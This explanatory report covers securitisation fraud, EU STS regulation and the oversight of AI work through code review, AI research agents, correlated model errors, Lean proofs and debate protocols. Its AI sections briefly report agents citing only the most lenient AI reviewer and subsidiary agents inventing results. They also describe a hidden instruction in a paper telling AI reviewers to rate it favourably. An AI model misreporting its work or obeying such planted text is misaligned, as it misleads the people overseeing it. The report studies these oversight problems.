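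The notes had traded at or above face value until the bankruptcy. They then fell below 10% of it.

#### Where the cases stand

Former chief financial officer Jerome Kollar and finance executive Ameryn Seibold pleaded guilty in December 2025. National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026) reports that David Goodgame, the former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty in June 2026. All three are cooperating with prosecutors. Daniel Chu, the founder and chief executive, has pleaded not guilty to eight counts, and his trial is due to start on January 25, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Federal Investigators Face Scrutiny Over Electronic Evidence Search in Tricolor Criminal Case*. Cameron's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Gets Partial Win Over Device Searches* (2026) reports that a judge in November 2026 barred prosecutors from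 using some of the evidence from searches of Chu's communications but allowed the rest.

Investors who held more than $270 million of Tricolor's notes sued JPMorgan, Barclays and Fifth Third, which had lent to the company and whose affiliates had underwritten the notes. The investors argued that the banks wanted fees and needed the securitizations to get their own loans repaid. The banks replied that the allegations amounted to negligence at most, as Stempel reports in *JPMorgan, Barclays et Fifth Third obtiennent gain de cause dans un procès*. Each bank had lost at least $100 million on Tricolor. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit in June 2026. The following month he explained that the investors had not established the banks' motives, according to Price (2026) in *Rakoff Tells Investors Big Banks Were Tricolor Fraud Victims*.

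Motive mattered because Tricolor's notes were sold privately. Davis+Gilbert (2026), another law firm, explains that the noteholders generally cannot bring a Securities Act claim for false statements in a prospectus, so they have to prove intent or recklessness under a different law. The housing agency that sued Nomura won its refund without proving that Nomura meant to deceive anyone. Buyers of private deals therefore give up a remedy as well as some disclosure.

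#### The checks that existed

Tricolor's banks received loan-level reports several times a month, with account numbers, vehicle identification numbers, balances and payments. According to the investors, a 2022 audit found that Tricolor lacked the controls to keep its loan data accurate. In 2024 an auditor found badly overdue loans listed as good collateral and payments it could not match to bank records. It also planned to test for double pledging, but Tricolor obstructed the work and the auditor never finished the test. The investors say that no one told them about these findings.

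A buyer looking for tampered pools may face a search that no computer can finish. A laptop can find a car that appears on two lists in a few seconds, but only if someone has both lists. A bank that lent to Tricolor could compare the loans backing its credit line with those in the securitizations its affiliate underwrote, but it needed a rival bank's list to find loans that Tricolor had also pledged there.

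The data also came from Tricolor. *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole* (Romero, 2026) describes SEC allegations of faked vehicle numbers and doctored monthly reports. A fake vehicle number can defeat a search for duplicates, and a report that matches the company's own records is weak evidence if the company has altered both. Some inconsistencies were still visible. Hogan Lovells' *Money For Nothing* (2026) recounts that Tricolor's lenders eventually noticed that balances were not falling on loans reported as up to date. In a recorded call from August 2025, Chu worried that an auditor might tell them to "pull this up on your screen".

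A small independent sample would probably have exposed the fictitious loans. A checker could have drawn 50 loans from the trusts' pools, with each loan's chance of selection proportional to its balance, and confirmed each one with the borrower and the state's vehicle records. If the trustee's figures are right, about three of the 50 would have been fictitious, with only a 4% chance of drawing none. About 12 more would have been loans that Tricolor had pledged elsewhere, but borrowers don't know who else has a claim on their loans. To find those, the checker would have needed the other lenders' lists, or an independent custodian that held the only valid copy of each contract and refused to accept the same contract twice.

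## Limiting what may be sold: simple, transparent and standardized securitizations

American rules now give buyers more to check but put few limits on what a deal may contain. The European Union also restricts the product itself. Since 2019, a securitization that meets a list of conditions can carry the label "simple, transparent and standardised", or STS. The label is optional, but banks need less capital to hold labelled tranches. The conditions, in *Regulation (EU) 2017/2402 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), exclude most of what made CDOs hard to evaluate, so ordinary analysis of a pool of loans should be enough.

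### The conditions for the label

| Condition | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| The issuing entity buys the loans outright (a "true sale"), and the sale stands if the seller goes bankrupt. The seller warrants that, as far as it knows, nobody else has a claim on them | Several lenders with claims on the same loans, as alleged at Tricolor |
| The pool holds one type of loan, and no tranches or derivatives | CDOs that depended on the correlation between pools |
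| Loans must meet criteria set in advance, and nobody may trade them at discretion | Managers who went on buying and selling after investors had paid |
| The lender applied the same standards as for loans it keeps, and didn't tell home buyers or brokers that it might not verify their information | Invented incomes |
| If junior holders can get principal early, a trigger must stop this when the pool deteriorates | Magnetar's CDOs without triggers |
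| Buyers get at least five years of default and loss data on similar loans | New kinds of mortgage with no track record |
| An independent party checks a sample of the loans before the sale, including the accuracy of the data | False descriptions in the prospectus, as in Nomura's deals |
| Buyers get a cash-flow model before pricing and for as long as they hold the tranche | Waterfalls that buyers couldn't calculate |

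Five years of data is a weak requirement, since Heitfield's simulations showed that estimates from so short a history can be far off. The article on the sample check sets no sample size and doesn't require the seller to publish how many loans failed the check, so a buyer may learn less from it than from the filings that American rules require. The EU went further than the SEC on the waterfall, however, since the SEC proposed a similar program but never adopted it.

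Loans to risky borrowers can qualify for the label, and two labelled tranches can carry very different risks, so the label is not a measure of credit quality. Billio and colleagues found that labelled mortgage deals had fewer late payments. This is encouraging, but part of the difference arises because the seller must leave out loans that are already in default.

The original conditions also excluded synthetic deals. Since 2021, a separate version of the label has been available for synthetic deals in which a bank buys protection on loans it keeps on its books. Unlike Paulson in ABACUS, the protection buyer in these deals owns the loans.

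### The ban on re-securitization

The EU bans re-securitization in all deals, labelled or not. A single securitization tranche among 10,000 loans makes a deal a re-securitization under the legal definition, as reproduced by EU Monitor. Buyers therefore no longer have to estimate the correlation between pools, which the rating agencies got badly wrong.

Deals from before 2019 are exempt. A supervisor can also allow a new re-securitization to wind up a failing bank, to keep one from failing, or to protect investors when borrowers have stopped repaying the underlying loans. Some short-term funding programmes fully backed by a bank are exempt too, if they add no second layer of tranches. Buyers of a permitted re-securitization must monitor both the tranches and the assets underneath them.

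Investors can still combine tranches from many pools by buying them through a fund. The fund's investors share all losses equally, so none of them holds a supposedly safe tranche backed by risky tranches.

### Keeping 5% of the risk

The same regulation requires the seller (the original lender or the company that arranges the deal) to keep at least 5% of the risk and forbids it to hedge that share. The ban on hedging would have stopped Goldman from betting against CDOs while advertising its own stake in them, but not Magnetar, which was an outside investor.

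The seller can choose how to keep its 5%, and the choice matters. Suppose the pool has 100 mortgages of $1,000 each, and the seller replaces a good mortgage with one it knows will pay nothing.

- If it keeps 5% of every tranche, it bears $50 of the extra loss and the buyers bear $950.
- If it keeps the junior tranche, which covers the first $5,000 of losses, it bears the full $1,000 as long as no more than four other mortgages fail. After the fifth failure, further losses cost it nothing.
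- If it keeps a random 5% of the loans that would otherwise have gone into a larger pool, it bears 5% of the damage on average.

In two of the three cases, a seller with bad loans still gains a lot by selling them. The regulation therefore also forbids a lender from choosing loans to sell with the aim that they do worse than comparable loans it keeps. A supervisor that suspects this must compare the two groups' performance over at most four years. It can impose a penalty only if the sold loans did significantly worse and the lender intended this.

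The rule addresses the tampering described by Arora and colleagues, since a pool full of lemons should do worse than the loans the lender kept. But the comparison comes after the losses, and it works only if the lender kept similar loans. The rule also lets the seller choose which loan goes into which pool, a choice that Zuckerman's published network would remove.

The United States also has a 5% rule, but in 2018 an appeals court exempted managers of collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) that securitize corporate loans bought on the open market. The court reasoned that these managers never owned the loans themselves.

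### Who confirms that a deal qualifies

The seller itself declares that a deal meets the conditions and notifies the European Securities and Markets Authority, which publishes a list of these deals. The seller may hire a third-party verifier to check the declaration. The verifier needs a licence, can't be a rating agency, and can't advise or audit the seller. Its fee must be based on its costs and can't depend on the result.

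Hiring a verifier doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. The seller is still liable for the false declaration if a deal turns out not to qualify, and buyers still have to do their own checks. A verifier that does poor work can lose its licence.

As with ratings, the seller chooses and pays the verifier. But most of the conditions concern facts about the contract or the pool, such as whether the pool contains a tranche of another deal. Two honest verifiers should rarely disagree about these facts, so a seller gains less by shopping around than it does with ratings.

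### What the label saves in capital

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, published similar criteria with securities regulators in 2015. It calls deals that meet the criteria "simple, transparent and comparable", or STC, and in 2016 it agreed to lower capital requirements for these deals. The EU put lower capital requirements for STS deals into law. According to a recital of *Regulation (EU) 2017/2401 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the market's recovery should rest on sound and prudent practices.

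The standard formula starts from K, the capital that a bank would need if it owned the loans directly, as a share of their value. For a tranche that covers losses from A to D, where A is at least K, the bank needs capital equal to this share of the tranche:

*pK* / (*D* − *A*) × (e^(−(*A* − *K*)/(*pK*)) − e^(−(*D* − *K*)/(*pK*)))

The number *p* is a surcharge for the risks of securitization itself. It is 0.5 for a labelled deal, 1 for an unlabelled one and 1.5 for a re-securitization. Suppose the pool consists of loans to unrated companies, for which K is 8%, and the senior tranche covers all losses above 15%.

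| Senior tranche | Capital per €100 of the pool | Capital per €100 of the tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | €8 | €0.82 |
| Unlabelled | €8 | €3.92 |
| Re-securitization of assets with the same K | €8 | €8.00 |
| Re-securitization of middle tranches (5% to 15%) of unlabelled pools | €77 | €97 |

The label reduces the requirement by almost 80%. The third row is the legal minimum for a re-securitization, slightly above the formula's result. The last row is the CDO built from middle tranches in the first section. Here K is above the attachment point, so the bank needs a full euro of capital for every euro of the tranche below K. Before 2008, banks treated the top tranches of such CDOs as nearly riskless. Today a bank that holds one has to fund almost all of it with its own capital. (Large banks often use a different formula based on their own models, so their figures vary.)

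### Whether the rules cost too much

The formula also illustrates the industry's main complaint, that banks need more capital for a securitization than for the loans behind it. An outside bank that buys all the tranches of the unlabelled pool has the same risk as one that buys the loans, but it needs €16 of capital per €100 instead of €8, or €12 if the pool has the label. The European Commission (2025) accepted much of the complaint when it proposed a reform in June 2025. It argued that high operating costs and overly conservative capital rules keep many issuers and investors out of the market. European deals had also defaulted far less often in the crisis than American ones.

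Defenders reply that the surcharge covers the risks that the seller knows more than the buyer and that the model used to set a tranche's attachment point is wrong. Both problems occurred before 2008, and both affect a bank that makes and keeps its own loans less. This is a good argument for some surcharge, but it doesn't explain why the surcharge should be 1 rather than 0.5.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, evaluated the international reforms in January 2025. It found that risk retention and the new capital rules had made the market more resilient, and it found no strong evidence that they had materially harmed lending. The evaluation covered the global rules, so it provides little evidence about the cost of the EU's own paperwork. The European supervisory authorities had advised in 2022 that lower capital requirements alone would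 not revive the market. Their 2025 review of the regulation recommended simpler reporting and more proportionate checks by buyers.

EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to revitalise EU securitisation market* (2026) notes that the market is far below its pre-crisis peak, which critics blame on the rules. The decline by itself is weak evidence for that, because some of the peak consisted of products that should not return, and banks later had cheaper ways to raise money, including loans from the European Central Bank.

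### Whether a label stops buyers from checking

The opposite complaint is that a label repeats the mistake of AAA ratings. Banks bought AAA tranches partly because they needed little capital to hold them, and the STS label now also lowers the capital they need. A buyer with a thin profit margin has little reason to check anything beyond the label.

The regulation lets buyers rely on the seller's declaration "to an appropriate extent", but not "solely or mechanistically". They have to study the waterfall and its triggers, run regular stress tests, and be able to show their supervisor that they thoroughly understand the tranche and its loans. A European bank that bought a tranche without reading its documents would now be breaking the law, which it would not have been in 2006.

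A legal duty doesn't cover the cost of the analysis, though. The more convincing reply is that the label reduces that cost. With one pool, one type of loan and a working cash-flow model, a buyer can do in days the analysis that took Citigroup months for its CDOs. The buyer benefits only if he still does the analysis, and he can't learn from the label whether the default rate in his model is right.

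### The reform of 2025 and 2026

Both complaints came up in the negotiations over the Commission's proposal. Roux (2026), in *EU full assembly approves securitization deal, opening talks with member states*, reports that the European Parliament approved its version in May 2026 by 294 votes to 194. The Greens and the radical left opposed it for loosening capital and transparency rules. AFME, a trade body for European banks, had instead complained that the member states' version would still constrain transfers of credit risk.

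Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on October 21, 2026. They still have to approve the final text, so the 2017 rules remained in force in November. The table draws on EUbusiness and on *Securitisation* (2026), an account of the agreement by the law firm Walkers.

| Check | What the agreement does |
|---|---|
| Conditions for the label | Keeps the label, with targeted changes, for instance to let insurers take part in synthetic deals |
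| Third-party verifiers | Puts them under supervision at EU level |
| Buyers' own analysis | Reduces the administrative burden, and leaves penalties for breaches to each member state |
| Data on private deals | Introduces a simplified report, open only to investors and regulators |
| Capital for senior labelled tranches | Lowers the minimum risk weight to between 5% and 7% for "resilient" deals |

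A risk weight is the share of a holding's value that counts when a bank calculates its required capital, which is usually 8% of that share. The minimum risk weight for senior labelled tranches is now 10%, so a €100 million holding needs at least €800,000 of capital. At the new minimum of 5% to 7%, it would need €400,000 to €560,000. A deal counts as resilient only if it meets extra criteria when the seller creates it. According to the Council of the EU (2025), these criteria protect the senior tranche and reduce the risks from faulty models and conflicts of interest. A&O Shearman's *EU securitisation reform* (2025) reports that Parliament's negotiator had doubts about adding another category to a framework meant to be simple.

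The negotiators also discussed waiving some checks entirely. In July, subject to a wider agreement on the waivers, they provisionally agreed on when a guarantee could replace the buyer's due diligence and the seller's 5% stake. Walkers' *EU Securitisation Review* (2026) gives the threshold as 10% for labelled deals and 15% for others, and reports that banks could not act as guarantors. A guarantee protects the buyer, but a buyer who relies on one without examining the loans must be sure it is large enough, and the insurers of 2008 had guaranteed far more than they could pay.

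The rules for private deals are moving in the opposite direction. Sellers have never had to send data on these deals to a central repository, and Walkers calls the change to required reporting "profound". If supervisors can compare loan lists across deals, they can check whether the same loan appears in two of them, which no single lender to Tricolor could do.

The United Kingdom replaced its copy of the EU regulation in November 2024. DLA Piper, another law firm, explains that all the STS conditions are now in the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority, which can change them without a new act of Parliament. The EU's changes will not automatically apply in the UK, so a seller who wants the label in both markets may have to meet two sets of conditions.

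## The same steps when people check the work of AI systems

The evaluator's six steps also apply to products other than securities. A company that has an AI system write its software, or a mathematician who receives a proof from one, is also an overseer, meaning someone who must judge work they did not produce. The clearest evidence on how well overseers do this comes from programming, machine-learning research and mathematics in 2025 and 2026.

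### More code than people can read

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request". A colleague reviews it, and if it passes, someone merges it into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

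The average active developer went from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, and by the end AI wrote about 90% of them. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

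If the 89% also holds for early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human reviewer then. In the time the same company took to produce those 100, it now produces 310, and about 99 of them have no human reviewer, which is nine times as many as in early 2025.

Yet the merge rate barely fell, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because reviewers decide what to merge. If they become more lenient, a merge means less, just as a passing grade on a mortgage meant less once lenders had loosened their guidelines.

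The revert rate is better evidence, because a revert usually means that someone found a problem after the merge. If lighter review had let through much more broken code, reverts should have risen. But a smaller decline in quality can leave the rate almost unchanged. Suppose 2% of changes have a serious defect and careful review catches half of them. Without careful review, the share of merged changes with a serious defect doubles from 1% to 2%. If one in five of these defects leads to a revert during the study, and developers revert another 2% of changes for unrelated reasons, the revert rate rises only from 2.2% to 2.4%.

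Developers can also repair a defect without undoing the change that introduced it. In one study, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage.

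Code review has become less thorough too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For other changes the figure was 46%, so human-written code also got less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review.

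*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Pull requests from four of the five AI systems it studied drew more comments than those written by people. A comparison by He and colleagues also found about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones by the same author in the same month. But both findings compare AI-written changes with human-written ones, so reviewers may look harder at the AI's code and still read everything less carefully than they did two years ago.

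### Experts who had already worked on the question

Quality is easier to judge when the evaluator knows the problem well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent that could plan and carry out experiments by itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

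They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such signals would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

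An ordinary conference reviewer might have missed some of this. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances, much as an issuer could publish only its best rating. The agents did something similar with AI review tools. In their final reports, both cited the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, although the other tools they used were far more critical.

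Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults, but stronger models may do better. The graders could judge the work in such detail because they had spent months on the same question, so the method has a narrower use than the result might suggest.

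### A second AI as the checker

An overseer without enough experts of that kind can ask another AI system to check the work. The software company did this on a large scale. In the NeurIPS experiment, the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

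A second check is most useful if the checker makes different mistakes from the author. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong.

| Data | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

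Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had publicly stated a connection between them. An overseer who picked these two models for diversity would have gotten almost none, like an investor who buys two CDOs that turn out to hold the same bonds.

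To see how this affects a check, suppose every model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong, and the overseer accepts an answer only if all the checking models choose it too. In the last column, every model gives the same wrong answer to 3% of the questions, an illustrative figure, and the remaining errors are independent.

| Number of checkers | Wrong answers accepted, all errors independent | Wrong answers accepted, 3% shared |
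|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.011% | 3.0% |

Adding more checkers can never bring the figures in the last column below 3%, just as adding more pools to a CDO-squared could not protect its senior holders from a risk that all the pools shared.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are after allowing for their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The paper's own measure builds on this calculation, but also takes into account which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

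Nine models then graded other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher grades to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between grade and similarity. This is partly because accurate models resemble each other, but the effect remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

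Both studies used models that are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from code or proofs, so the exact numbers may not apply to newer models or to those tasks. But both found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, so newer models are not obviously safer to use as checks on one another.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the argument. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer verifies that every step follows from the previous ones, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Epoch AI, a research institute, requires Lean proofs in a test based on open problems. The alternative was to use only problems whose answer is an object that a program can test, such as a graph, but this excludes most open problems and still results in some wrong answers being accepted and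 some correct ones rejected.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

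OpenAI had published a smaller set in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. There it said it had helped formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. It called the October manuscripts "raw research data" and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

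At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. It did not report outside confirmation of the best-known claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to have errors, possibly serious.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. This raises the same issue as who chose the assets in a structured product. Suppose the model failed on 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, and in 1% of those cases it wrote a wrong proof convincing enough to get past OpenAI's checks. Then 36 of the 372 published results, about one in ten, would be wrong. A reader who sees only the published results can't estimate that share. A Lean proof makes the issue much less important, because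 a correct proof is correct however many failures came before it.

Asking another AI system doesn't establish whether the other results are correct. According to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of them, and it called the result a serious hallucination. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right, but Kim and colleagues found that a model underrates models better than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

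Even when a Lean proof is valid, people still have to check some things, most importantly whether the theorem in the code is the one that mathematicians care about. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. If someone translates this into Lean and leaves out the word "positive", a model can disprove it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean will accept the disproof because it is valid, but it doesn't refute Fermat's theorem. Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject, and who also checks the definitions that the statement uses.

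The written paper can also differ from the code. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, along with a Lean proof. The problem is a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but the proof in the paper, which people are trying to learn from, is still unchecked. The SEC's plan for waterfalls in Python would have raised the same problem whenever the program and the contract disagreed.

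Lean doesn't make a proof readable or important either. One of Lee's colleagues could not understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Outsiders also can't use any of these checks on a proof they haven't seen. In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI is letting a committee of five physicists decide when to release the proof, so everyone else has to rely on them for now.

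### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a CDO buyer, the overseer of an AI system can run the system again, ask it to explain a step, or ask for the same result in a form that is easier to check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and that formalizing and verifying the solution took another 17. Theoretical protocols for checking stronger systems also require that the overseer can question them. Rerunning is the weakest of these options because a model may repeat its mistake.

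Developers can also retrain a system when someone finds a fault. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better AI researchers. But a measure may stop working once it becomes a target, a concern that He and colleagues raise about counting merged pull requests. A system trained to satisfy a flawed reviewer may learn to exploit the reviewer's flaws.

An AI system does not necessarily have a seller's motive. Paulson wanted the bonds in ABACUS to fail, but the agents in the NeurIPS experiment dropped attractive claims when their own tests contradicted them. Subsidiary agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught all five. Two projects can't show that AI systems never mislead their overseers, but these failures look more like those of UBS, which believed its own valuations, than like Goldman's.

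People who use or sell AI systems can still have such a motive. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and it benefits if they impress people. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper that contained an instruction, in tiny, camouflaged type, for any AI reviewer to judge it favourably. A human reader would hardly notice it, but a reviewer who passed the paper to an AI system might get a biased verdict.

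In other ways, the overseer of an AI system is worse off than a CDO investor. Mortgage borrowers either pay or don't, so by 2009 investors knew which CDOs had failed. Some software errors are also obvious because the program crashes. But a mistaken research conclusion may never cause a visible failure, and later work can build on it. An AI system's work also often has no market price. Prices were a poor guide to CDOs before 2007, but they let hedge funds make fortunes by finding bad mortgages and betting against them, which nobody can do in the same way with a manuscript.

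An overseer can partly make up for this by testing the system on questions that someone has already answered, as Kirgis and colleagues did. The results are something like a default record for the system. But they cover only work that people can do themselves, so the overseer has to guess how far they apply to work that people can't do.

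## What complexity theory says about checking a more capable system

An overseer can sometimes check work that they could not have done themselves. Factoring a huge number can be infeasible, for example, but checking the factors takes only a multiplication. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose answers may be hard to find but come with a short proof that a checker can confirm in polynomial time.

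Many questions have no such proof. Suppose an AI system reports the number of primes with at most 100 digits. The answer fits on two lines, but nothing in it shows that it is right, and recomputing it with the best method known in 2018 would take around 10⁵⁰ steps.

### Two systems and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system attack the first one's answer. The two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

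Counting primes shows how this could work:

1. System A states the total, and how many of the primes are in each half of the range.
2. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. System B says which half.
3. A divides that half in two and gives new counts, and B again picks a wrong one.
4. After about 333 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

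The judge does some addition and one test, although the full count covers 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. If B always picks a half for which A gave a wrong count, A can win only by telling the truth from the start.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

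The proof assumes that both systems play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge always gets the last step right. In the example, B needs the correct count for every half, which takes as much computation as the original question. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest system needs only polynomial time. But the systems have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. The protocols save the judge's time but not the systems', and the full argument may be too long for the systems to produce.

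### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges (*Debate update*). They found that a dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a fatal error that is very hard to find. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument goes wrong.

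Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one is wrong. If neither side can tell which step is wrong, B has to pick one at random, and the judge examines the flawed step in only one debate out of 1,000. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge must examine 950 steps, so the debate saves almost no work.

A correct argument of the same length looks nearly identical. B claims there must be a flaw somewhere, A denies it, and the step the judge examines is fine. The judge's mistakes make it harder to tell the two apart. If he wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, he will find about ten "flaws" in a perfect argument of 1,000 steps.

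Sampling works much better if the conclusion still holds when a few steps are wrong. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, checking 29 random steps of a failed argument gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are robust in this way, or short enough to search at random.

Tampered pools also hide a few bad items among many good ones, but the seller knows where they are, and a regulator with access to his records could find out. The system that wrote an obfuscated argument may not know where the flaw is, in which case questioning it helps the overseer little. However, the opposing debater knows that the conclusion is false, while a buyer of tampered pools may not even suspect a problem. The debater's difficulty is proving to the judge that the conclusion is false without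 locating the error.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reduces the second system's task from finding the flaw to giving reasonable probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes, and the prover gets a small initial reward that is larger the more the estimator agrees with it.
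2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim. If this differs from the old one, the prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. The stakes rise with each round.
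5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the human's answer replaces the estimator's new probability.

Suppose the prover splits the flawed argument of 1,000 steps into ten parts, then splits one of those into ten smaller parts, and then one of those into ten single steps. The estimator can detect that exactly one step is wrong but can't locate it. It therefore rates the whole argument as unsound, but gives each of the first ten parts a 90% chance of being sound. That rises to 99% for each of the smaller parts and 99.9% for each single step.

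The prover can now bet that 99.9% is too low. It gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average it gains nothing, even though the estimator hasn't found the flaw in the argument.

This can go wrong when the argument is correct. A dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities and insist that one step must be wrong. Its estimate for any single step would be off by only 0.1 percentage points, so an honest prover would gain very little by exposing the error. The protocol therefore has to reject correct arguments of this kind along with the flawed ones.

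Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable to guarantee that an honest prover can win. An argument is stable if, when the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. The table shows ρ for three arguments.

| Argument | Subclaims that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All of 1,000 steps must hold | 1 | 1,000 |
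| Most of 99 studies must support a drug, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| Most of 99 studies must support a drug, and 66 do | 17 | 3.9 |

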